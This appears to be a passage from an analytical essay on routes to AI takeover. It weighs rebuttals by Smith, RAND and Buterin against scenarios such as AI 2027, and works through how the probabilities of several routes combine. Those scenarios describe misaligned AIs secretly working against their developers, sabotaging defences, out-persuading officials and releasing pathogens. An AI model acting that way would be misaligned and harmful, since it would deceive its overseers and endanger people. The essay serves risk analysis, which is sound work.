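Smith listed six ways in which humanity could die out fairly quickly: nuclear war, biological weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, mass suicide, extermination by robots, and environmental catastrophe. He then asked how a language model could bring about each one. His method resembles RAND's, but his reasons were about the technology. "All they do is talk", he wrote. He argued that a chatbot could not fire missiles unless someone built an absurd launch system around it, that robots do not act by reading text, and that a terrorist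 who got weapon-making instructions from a chatbot could have found the same ones with a search engine.

The last route Smith considered was persuasion. He argued that cults and despots already talk people into destructive acts, so if a persuasive chatbot could defeat our safeguards, some human fanatic would eventually do so anyway. This argument depends less on what chatbots can do, but it assumes that they would not add much to the number of attempts. A safeguard that withstands one fanatic in a decade may fail against thousands of persistent ones.

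He also quoted a scenario in which AIs rob a bank, trick a laboratory into making a dangerous organism and pay someone to release it. He answered that no existing system could deal with a bank's computers or disguise its internet address unless engineers specifically built and trained it to.

Several readers thought Smith was attacking a position nobody held, since people in AI safety feared the successors of these models rather than the models themselves. One asked whether we were supposed to worry about AGI only after someone had invented it. In a comment on Noahpinion, Smith replied that language models differ from AGI in kind, so it was a mistake to see them as a step toward it.

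### What Smith got wrong

In February, Smith (2026) told readers in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity's destiny was now mostly out of its hands, and some of them wrote to ask what had happened. He explained in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that this was partly because his rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood, but that he had also become much more worried about AI killing people than he was in 2023.

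Smith wrote that he had failed to see that computer code is just another language. In some respects it is easier to learn, because the model can test whether a program works. By 2026, language models could write software from start to finish with little help. Smith still thinks he was right about the chatbots of early 2023, but he had confused a chatbot, which is one way of using a language model, with everything the underlying technology could do.

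The correction added starvation to his list as a seventh item. Software runs almost all the farm machinery in rich countries, and Smith expects AI to write that software soon. An AI could then sabotage it, and there might be too few human programmers left to repair the damage. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who used AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who worked by hand.

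Smith's 2023 list left out this danger, which is awkward for anyone who relies on such lists. He says he should have thought of it earlier, because E. M. Forster had imagined something similar in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops."

However, starvation is not his greatest fear. He expects many competing AIs, so if the one that looks after the tractors goes rogue, farmers could call in another to fix them, unless the AIs colluded or the rogue one locked people out. He is also less concerned about robots. To do without people, an AI would have to control mining, chip manufacturing, data centres and the factories that make the robots, and it would need a better long-term memory. Smith says this is not imminent, though he does not claim it is impossible.

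He now worries most about engineered disease, which he had dismissed in 2023 with the comparison to search engines. He imagines a terrorist using AI both to design pathogens and to break into automated laboratories that could make them. He admits that he is not a biologist and does not know whether this is possible. Such an attack would be misuse by a person rather than a takeover by an AI, but his change of view shows how much his rebuttal depended on the AI products of 2023.

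### Does making a weapon need hands-on knowledge?

A stronger version of the search-engine argument is that instructions are not enough. Much laboratory skill, like riding a bicycle, is *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. If making a biological weapon depends on such skill, an AI that can only give advice will not help a beginner much.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, seven months after the extinction study. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who built an explosive through complex chemical syntheses, and earlier efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they identify the factors that make a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can describe those factors in words.

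Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on a difficult laboratory procedure with a live virus. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon, and that safety tests that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They want better tests, but think broader measures may also be necessary.

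The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. We can't infer from one man's success with explosives how many others tried and failed, and his success may not carry over to pathogens. A beginner with accurate advice may also fail to carry it out correctly in a laboratory. Smith cites a separate test in which researchers from the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio and two universities asked difficult questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise. This makes it hard to argue that only experts have access to this knowledge, but the test did not require anyone to do the experiments.

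The dispute over tacit knowledge matters less for AI takeover than for terrorism. Even if the work requires years of practice, an AI with money could look for people who already have that experience. RAND's extinction study allowed for this by letting the AI use either human help or capable robots. Tacit knowledge is then an obstacle mainly to lone amateurs, while an AI would have to find skilled people willing to help, or deceive them about what they were making.

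### How long each rebuttal lasts

How long a rebuttal lasts depends on what would have to change to overturn it. Overturning Smith's required only better software, which some of the world's richest companies were already trying to build. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons would hold unless the number of warheads changed or someone found a way to kill survivors all over the world.

| Rebuttal | What it rests on | What would overturn it |
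|---|---|---|
| Some people would survive a nuclear war | Fuel in cities, dispersed population, size of arsenals | Far larger arsenals, or a second catastrophe before survivors recover |
| Isolated communities would outlast a pandemic | Distance, and time to react | An AI that can still act after society collapses |
| AI cannot manage without human workers | The state of robotics | Continued progress in robotics |
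| A beginner cannot make a weapon from instructions | The limits of written advice | Better guidance, or hired specialists |
| Language models only talk | The chatbots of 2023 | Models that write and run code, which people had by 2026 |

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has offered a different sort of rebuttal, based on defences that people could build. Such rebuttals hold only as long as people maintain the defences.

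The longest-lasting rebuttals are also narrow. The dispersal of the human population is a good reason to doubt that bombs could cause extinction, and it will remain one for decades, but it is almost irrelevant to takeover. Smith's argument that language models can only talk was much broader. If it were true, they could not seize power by force, rob banks or run a hidden base. But within three years it was wrong about the technology.

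The limits of current AI count as evidence when a warning is about the near future. Amodei gave six to twelve months for AI to take over the internet, so what today's systems fail to do matters a lot in assessing that claim. Those failures count for very little against a forecast about 2100. Smith's post was a reasonable answer to people who feared the chatbots of 2023, but the readers who complained were asking about later systems.

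## Could defences be built against each route in turn?

A rebuttal that relies on AI lacking some ability no longer holds once AI gains that ability. Vitalik Buterin tried to avoid this problem in his response to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. He assumed that AI soon becomes enormously capable and asked why only the attacker would benefit.

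### The "Race" ending

In the story, researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs in 2027 that its best AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, so an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By the end of the year, Agent-5 is advising senior politicians and military leaders. In 2028 it persuades the armed forces that they need its weapons to match China's, while China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. The two AIs then broker a peace under which a single successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves only the AIs, though people believe it will serve everyone. It expands a robot economy until mid-2030, when it releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones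 to kill the survivors.

The pathogens come very late in the story, two and a half years after December 2027, which the writers describe as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Most of the story is about the handover of control, and the extinction follows from it. The writers say they are not particularly attached to this version, and they compare AI to a stronger chess player, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

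### Buterin's answer

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument, although he expects slower progress. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, which fits badly with a story in which medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

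He then takes the AI's tools one at a time, starting with disease. He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne infection by a factor of four, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected by a factor of three, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. The usual textbook estimate is that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so dividing by 18 would bring even measles down to about one new case per patient or fewer, and outbreaks would stop growing.

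These factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. They also describe existing diseases, whereas an attacker who knew about the filters would look for a pathogen that got past them. Buterin also proposes equipment that sequences any virus in the environment, including unknown ones, and this would protect better against a secret attack. The scenario's pathogens have to infect almost everyone before anybody notices, and they probably could not if such equipment were widely used.

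Buterin argues that the AI could not count on a clean victory, and that even a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. He still thinks that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his measures against infection do not cover mosquito-sized drones.

The model that Sotala borrowed from Shulman supports him on this. An AI that values success at 100, failure at 0 and its present position at 90 will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 90%. Consensus-1 already runs most of the economy, so it has a lot to lose. But it can also wait, and in the scenario it waits unusually long to be sure. If defences deterred it from killing people, it would still be in charge, so in this case deterrence could prevent extinction without reversing the takeover.

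Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. He expects defenders to end up with a strong advantage, because developers will be able to run superhuman bug finders, or tools that prove code correct, before they release software. As evidence, he cites a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, though the figures come from a survey by an AI research tool. He accepts that in the short run, an attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would discover many vulnerabilities.

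His stronger argument is a dilemma for the scenario's writers, who imagine 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Either those copies could write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, or superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks secure software is impossible. In the scenario, however, the copies all work for the attacker and have no reason to secure anyone else's systems.

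### Persuasion, and the experiments of 2026

Perfect filters and secure code would be useless if an AI convinced people they were unnecessary. AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if its AI, Agent-5, were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe that it is trustworthy and gives excellent advice.

Buterin proposes a more fragmented internet, in which no single source reaches everybody, and personal AIs that run on each user's own device, are loyal to that user, and check what other AIs tell them. An early example of such an AI is a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for rumours and suspicious links. He doubts everyone could have such an assistant in time, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

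Since he wrote, researchers have measured how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated. The debaters among the persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions.

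| Persuader | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. During their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

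In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its conversations also contained fewer checkable claims, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very closely, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. People who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel their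 partner had lied.

These results give some support to both sides of the dispute over AI 2027. Limiting how much and how fast an AI could write removed its advantage, so a defence exists, but whoever runs the AI would have to impose the limit. People's failure to spot false claims also strengthens Buterin's case for giving them an assistant that can. Teaching people about AI is a less ambitious measure that may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that it gave some protection.

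The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore a poor way to win lasting control over anyone, but Agent-5 talks to officials for hours almost every day and can renew its influence each time. The experiments did not test anything like a decision to hand over military command, but they do suggest that an AI would not need a mysterious new power to out-argue the people who oversee it, a risk the researchers also raise.

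### Who controls the AIs that build the defences

An AI might also combine disease, hacking and persuasion. Buterin says that his defences would then work only under three conditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

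He thinks the first could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years, and argues that the other two are less hopeless than pessimists assume.

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and replied point by point. He agrees that a friendly AI could foil any particular strategy, such as a bioweapon, if it prepared in time. He also suspects that a real takeover would be messier than the one he described, perhaps a war instead of a single strike, and says he simplified it to keep the story short. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then for a friendly rival to exist. He imagines the leading AIs and their makers absorbing, joining with or crushing their competitors during 2028, though the published scenario does not say what happens to most of the other companies. He adds that in the "Race" ending nobody ever learns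 how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so Buterin's loyal assistants could not be built, because any AI clever enough for the job would be disloyal too.

Kokotajlo thinks even a friendly rival might be too late if it were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the lead, but he expects the work of making an AI trustworthy to set a careful company back by more than that. He also distinguishes surviving the first strike from winning. France might protect its power grid and networks from hacking, but it would still face an army of robots and drones built in the world's two largest economies.

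In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski replies more generally that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any plan we can list. Buterin cannot answer this appeal to an unlisted route in his essay, since he can only describe defences against attacks that somebody has described. Demski's other objection applies even to known attacks, because in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and they would also be developing the defensive technology. They could fail to invent a filter or sensor that would get in their way, or make a bad one. Another reader suggested that they might sell filters that stopped every virus except their own.

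Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could change the balance of power, defends Buterin on both points. He argues that a six-month lag should matter little when building physical infrastructure takes years. Slow construction would delay the attacker's robot factories, but it would also delay the defenders' filters and sensors, so it may help less than he hopes.

He also doubts that AIs could withhold defences without "tipping [their] hand". OpenBrain's staff do not want to die, so they could ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list of 50. If the AI missed a good idea that the humans found, that would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to sabotage the work.

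Kokotajlo argued that outside experts could list ten things OpenAI should do to avoid amassing unaccountable power, and that the company would quite possibly be doing none of them, without causing an outcry, because people disagree about what it should do. An AI could likewise fund showy defensive projects and neglect the ones that would stop it. The researcher Lukas Finnveden objected that OpenBrain's staff have far more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrust the AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust it, with a few worried employees lower down. Davidson thought it unlikely that the company would make the effort.

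Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defences even if nothing stopped them. He had not yet read Buterin's essay when he asked everyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had built, in advance, an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. He also noted that governments had not even shut down risky virus research after COVID-19. One missing product is thin evidence about a future in which defences are cheap and the danger is obvious. But his example shows that a defence can be possible and useful and still be absent when the harm arrives, and Buterin concedes that some of his own measures are unrealistic on a short timeline.

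The underlying disagreement is about who will control the AIs that build the defences. Buterin expects many groups to have capable AIs, so some of those AIs will work for the defenders. Kokotajlo and Demski expect one coalition of misaligned AIs to do nearly all the inventing. Buterin's rebuttals about disease, hacking and persuasion all assume that the defenders have AIs they can trust, so all three fail if that assumption is wrong.

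The dispute has a practical side because people can influence how widely AI spreads. Buterin would slow the most advanced systems, perhaps through a treaty on hardware, while making sure that no single project gets far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees that there are alternatives to building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned, and that longer timelines leave more room for defences. He challenged Buterin to write a dated rival scenario and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the loyal assistants. Kokotajlo's reason was that nobody could build them before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining them.

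### Would trustworthy AIs be enough?

If the defenders do have such AIs, whether they can hold off an attacker depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much effort it takes to stop an attack compared with launching it. If stopping an attack takes ten times as many resources as launching it, defenders need more than ten times the attacker's resources.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is optimistic about defence in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) because he thinks the harm a misaligned AI can do depends on its relative power. He compares it to North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs by some estimates. A state with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is poor and isolated today because others are much stronger. Barak argues that if defenders always use far more computing power for safety than attackers use for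 attacks, aligned AIs will discover each dangerous technology first and have time to prepare. He rejects the idea that beyond some level of intelligence a single misaligned AI means doom.

A commenter on the post replied that superintelligent AIs might compress a hundred years of technological progress into five. Defenders would then have to counter each of many lethal inventions before somebody used it. With misaligned superintelligences in the world, the commenter wrote, each such technology is "another disjunctive source of risk". Barak could therefore be right about most of them and still be wrong overall. Barak answered that this treats defence as infinitely harder than attack. The commenter denied this and gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Stopping an asteroid is possible, but nobody then could have done it in a few years.

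The asteroid example is a good reply because it shows that a finite cost can still be too high. But the commenter also wondered whether the argument puts too much of the burden on optimists, and in one respect it does. Defenders need a separate answer to every technology only if they wait for each attack and try to survive it. They could also stop a rogue AI from getting the laboratories, money or computers it needs for any of these technologies. The commenter accepts that this might be the only defence against some of them.

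Buterin is wary of this kind of prevention and would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He fears that a powerful AI could take over a system of universal surveillance and turn it on the public. Kokotajlo replies that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not practical. Policing can cover many weapons at once, while armour has to work against each one. But policing becomes a disaster if the wrong AI runs it, so the choice between them depends on who controls the AIs.

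The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes a position between Barak and the commenter. In his reply to *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* on LessWrong, he says that people might be able to win a war against a rogue AI, even one considerably more capable than they are. He suspects that defence is not at much of a disadvantage at the highest levels of technology. But it might require extreme measures, such as everyone living inside the equivalent of a maximum-security laboratory to be safe from engineered disease. He also thinks that about 50 expert biologists bent on maximum harm could probably make mirror bacteria, microbes built from mirror-image molecules, and that these would most likely kill most people. Another participant thought that this would be too hard and that defenders could counter it.

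*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, explores a world with more competition. It starts with three American companies only a month apart, one of which builds an aligned AI, Elara-3. This comes close to the world Buterin hopes for. Elara-3 has the advantage that it can tell the truth about itself, and people give it most of America's computing power. Its misaligned opponents, Agent-4 and a Chinese AI, can break laws without asking anyone's permission. They would also need only one field that favours attack, because they can concentrate on it.

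The misaligned AIs do not find a winning weapon in time, and estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%. They still have enough missiles, drones and pathogens to make a war terrible, so Elara-3 agrees to a settlement that leaves Earth to humanity and three quarters of the rest of space to them. The story's writer was more optimistic about alignment than colleagues on the project, and Kokotajlo found the outcome a little too hopeful, suggesting that a world war was also possible. The defences in this story prevent a takeover of Earth, but the misaligned AIs gain a great deal by being able to threaten one.

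## How do the chances of many routes combine?

Routes to takeover can succeed or fail together, as Buterin's three answers do. The stronger this tendency among the routes, the less the overall risk falls when a skeptic rebuts one of them.

### Five routes at 5% each

Suppose, for illustration, that there are five routes to takeover and each has a 5% chance of working. Suppose also that if any route would work, the AI finds it. This leaves aside how attackers choose between routes.

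Events are *independent* if learning that one has happened does not change the chance of the others, as with separate coin tosses. If the five routes are independent, it is easiest to start with the chance that they all fail. Each fails 95% of the time, so all five fail 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of the time, and at least one works 22.6% of the time. For any number of independent routes with chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the rule is

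P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Simply adding the five chances gives 25%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which two routes would both work.

Unless we assume the routes are independent, their separate chances only give a range for the total. The total is at least the chance of the most likely route, since takeover happens whenever that route works. It is at most the sum of the chances, and it equals the sum only if no two routes would ever work at the same time. For the five routes, the range is 5% to 25%. The total would be 5% if every route depended on the same stolen password, because then all five would work or none would. Two people who agree on the chance of each route can therefore still have estimates of the overall risk that differ by a factor of five.

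If the routes share a common cause, the total falls between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is both able and hostile, in which case each of the five routes has an independent 50% chance of working. Otherwise, no route works. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 10% × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 9.7%.

Suppose a skeptic proves that one of the five routes is impossible. If the routes are independent, the total chance of takeover falls from 22.6% to 18.5%. If they share the common cause, it falls only from 9.7% to 9.4%, because an able and hostile AI that has lost one route will nearly always have another that works. Halving the chance that the AI is able and hostile would cut the total from 9.7% to 4.8%.

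In every row of this table, each route has a 5% chance of working. The rows differ only in how much of that chance the routes share.

| Chance that the AI is able and hostile | Chance that each route then works | Total | Total with one route closed | Total with the first column halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (independent routes) | 5% | 22.6% | 18.5% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 20.5% | 17.2% | 10.2% |
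| 10% | 50% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 100% (all or none) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Each route closed removes more risk than the one before. In the third row, the total falls from 9.4% with one route closed to 8.75% with two, 7.5% with three, 5% with four and zero with all five. A skeptic who has rebutted four of the five routes has therefore removed slightly less than half of the risk.

### Why the route fails matters

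These sums assume that the skeptic's proof reveals nothing about the AI itself. This assumption is reasonable if the route fails because of a fact about the world, such as how widely people are spread out.

A route might instead fail because AI is weaker than people feared, which would make the other routes less likely too. Suppose we learn that one route would not work, but not why. The route was likely to fail if the AI is not both able and hostile, but had only a 50% chance of failing if it is. The chance that the AI is able and hostile therefore falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the total risk falls from 9.7% to 4.9%. Learning that one route fails can cut the risk by about a thirtieth or by half, depending on why it fails.

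Smith's 2023 claim that language models only talk was the stronger kind of rebuttal, because it counted against several routes at once.

### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers, who study how machines and plants fail, often need to know how much one component matters to a whole system. In 1969 the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a measure of this, now called *Birnbaum importance*. Rausand's *Component Importance* gives three equivalent ways to calculate it when components are independent. The first is the rate at which the system's reliability changes as the component's reliability changes. The second is the system's reliability when the component certainly works minus its reliability when the component certainly fails. The third is the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if this component does and fails if it doesn't.

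The measure applies to takeover if the AI's bid for power is the system and each route is a component. One of five independent routes is critical when the other four fail, which happens 0.95⁴ = 81.5% of the time. Multiplying this by the route's own 5% chance gives 4.1 percentage points, the amount the total fell when the skeptic closed one route.

Rausand warns that the first definition does not work when components share a cause of failure, though engineers sometimes still use the second. One solution is to treat the common cause as a separate component. In the example, a route is then critical only if the AI is able and hostile and the other four routes all fail, and the probability of this is 10% × 0.5⁴ = 0.6%. The common cause is critical whenever at least one route would work for an able and hostile AI, and the probability of this is 96.9%. Cutting the chance of an able and hostile AI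 by one percentage point therefore lowers the total about 155 times as much as cutting one route's success rate by one point.

The routes still deserve attention, because a point may be much easier to gain in one place than in another. Filtering the air in public buildings is well understood, while nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI is not hostile. Birnbaum importance measures only the benefit of an improvement, not the difficulty. It can also guide research. Rausand recommends starting with rough estimates and then looking for better data on the components that matter most. Here, that would mean spending less time refining the odds for each route and more on whether AIs will be able and hostile.

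The measure also helps when some routes are much more likely than others. Suppose one independent route has a 20% chance and the other four have 1.25% each, for a total of 23.9%. Ruling out the most likely route lowers the total to 4.9%, while ruling out one of the others lowers it only to 23.0%. Even a perfect rebuttal of one of the unlikely routes therefore reduces the total very little.

### What makes routes succeed or fail together

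**General ability** is the most obvious common cause. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that an AI very good at hacking could get computing power, steal money and information, and take over automated infrastructure. Each of these helps with many routes. He adds that the AI's hacking ability must be judged against the defences of its own time, so better computer security could weaken many routes at once.

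**Shared training** could give many AIs the same fault. Companies run many copies of one model, so a copy managing a power grid has the same underlying goals as a copy advising a minister. Rival companies may also train their models in similar ways. In Carlsmith's example, developers penalise an AI for lying and accidentally teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. If a widely used training method did this, routes to takeover that seem unrelated would all become more likely.

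**Our own uncertainty** links the estimates even if the routes are physically independent. A forecaster who overrates AI will probably overrate it for hacking, persuasion and weapons design alike, so the errors do not cancel out. Suppose the forecaster gives equal odds to strong defences, against which no route works, and weak defences, against which each route works 10% of the time. The total is then 20.5% (second row of the table), slightly below the figure for independent routes. More extreme uncertainty lowers it further. The forecaster should also expect good evidence about defences to change the estimates for all five routes together.

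**Harms that feed each other** might weaken society until an AI could succeed in a takeover that a healthy society would have stopped. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI might cause several harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth, and that each could leave society less able to deal with the others. Inequality might cause unrest, and disinformation might prevent people from agreeing on what to do. Emergencies also use up resources, as when COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.

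This raises the chances of the routes, whereas the common cause in the example only changed how they overlapped. Suppose a crisis would triple each route's chance from 5% to 15%, the crisis has a 20% chance of happening, and the routes are otherwise independent. The total chance then rises from 22.6% to 29.2%. Bales gives no such figures and claims only that the danger is plausible enough to explore. He deliberately focuses on bad outcomes, and accepts that a dramatic accident might instead lead to careful regulation that reduced other harms.

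Measures against one route can also make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to advanced models, which may keep them from dangerous users but also concentrates power among those who still have access. In the independent example, if closing one route raised the chance of each remaining route from 5% to 6.2%, the combined chance would not fall.

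### Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's objection

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six premises, assuming that the earlier ones were true, rather than adding up routes. The premises concern systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some important tasks. Soares criticised Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) and gave his own quick estimates.

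| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
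| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** |

Multiplying these figures does not require the premises to be independent, because each figure already takes the earlier premises as given, so any correlation should be accounted for when choosing the figures. Carlsmith called his estimates unstable. His low-end and high-end figures for the premises give totals of about 1% and about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also called the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if not all six premises were true. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity.

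The routes matter mainly in Carlsmith's fifth premise, where he gives misaligned AIs a 40% chance of going on to win, compared with 97% in the five-route example. His first four premises together have a probability of 13.5% and correspond roughly to the example's 10% chance of an able and hostile AI. If that 40% came from five equally good, independent routes, each would work about 10% of the time. Rebutting one would then lower his overall estimate from 5.1% to 4.3%, a cut of about a sixth.

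The effect of rebutting routes one at a time therefore depends on how likely a capable, hostile AI would be to succeed by each. Ruling out one route hardly matters if most would work, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but it matters a good deal if each is unlikely to work, as Carlsmith's figures suggest.

Soares disagrees with Carlsmith about most of the facts, but he also objects to the method. He argues that someone who tries to be reasonably uncertain will put each premise at around 50%, so the combined probability tends toward 1 in 2ⁿ for n premises. That is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Critics of the method call this mistake the *multi-stage fallacy*.

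Soares's own figures provide a little evidence for this. He got 77% when he estimated a three-premise version of the argument and 69% when he split it into six premises, although his views had not changed. Carlsmith got about 5% both ways, but that is weak evidence against the fallacy because he had tried to make his figures consistent.

Soares would make the probabilities of the later premises much more extreme. He argues that if the first two premises come true, some underlying force is probably driving all of them, so the rest become much more likely. He cites a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example of failing to make this adjustment. Discussing Donald Trump's nomination, Carlsmith suggests that if Trump was simply a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should make that a premise and estimate its probability directly. This is the same solution as treating the common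 cause as a component.

Carlsmith accepts much of the point about hidden forces and says he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise. An AI that could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage might well be able to do far worse, and Soares thinks few AIs could do the first but not the second. But Carlsmith replies that some predictions do require many things to happen. For example, nobody should raise their estimate of the odds of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack just because the calculation has several steps.

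*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite mistake. If people give a moderate probability to each of many routes, the total is very high. Five independent routes at 20% each give 67%, and ten give 89%. The post adds that people rarely do this calculation openly. They are more likely to say that the case is disjunctive and leave others to assume a large total.

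### The same argument in favour of survival

Skeptics can also use the rule for "at least one". In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the commentator Hanania argues that the case for doom fails if any one of the arguments against it is right. If there are ten such arguments and each has a 20% chance of being right, there is an 89% chance that at least one is. Hanania admits that he made up the probabilities for his own eight arguments.

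The proponents' argument has the same form, since ten independent routes at 20% each would give an 89% chance of takeover. The two conclusions can't both be right, so the rule alone doesn't establish either. Each side has to show that its items are independent and that any one of them would be enough.

The skeptics' arguments are probably not independent either. Several might be true for the same reason, such as a limit on how much power intelligence brings. Suppose there is a 40% chance that such a reason holds. If it does, each of the ten arguments has an independent 50% chance of being right, and if it doesn't, they are all wrong. Each argument still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is right is 40%, compared with 89% if they were fully independent.

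It is also unclear whether each argument is enough by itself to rule out a takeover. One of Hanania's is that intelligence has steeply diminishing returns, so a superintelligent AI would not be much more capable than a clever person. That would rule out many of Yudkowsky and Soares's predictions, but Karnofsky's scenario of 300 million AI copies does not require superhuman intelligence.

Soares raises a similar problem with Carlsmith's figures. Carlsmith had restated his argument as a list of ways to survive, any one of which would be enough, and got about a 95% chance of survival. Soares answered with an early version of his argument that survival requires several things at once. His example required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed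 that these were not his own estimates. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, for instance because even a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem.

The optimists have an advantage because they have several hopes, any one of which would block every route before an attack. Perhaps nobody will build an AI capable of takeover, ordinary training will make it friendly, researchers will solve alignment, or a smaller disaster will persuade governments to shut it down. We might also defeat an AI that attacks anyway. If each of these five hopes has only a 10% chance of saving us once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of takeover is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So someone who is pessimistic about each hope should still be far from certain of takeover.

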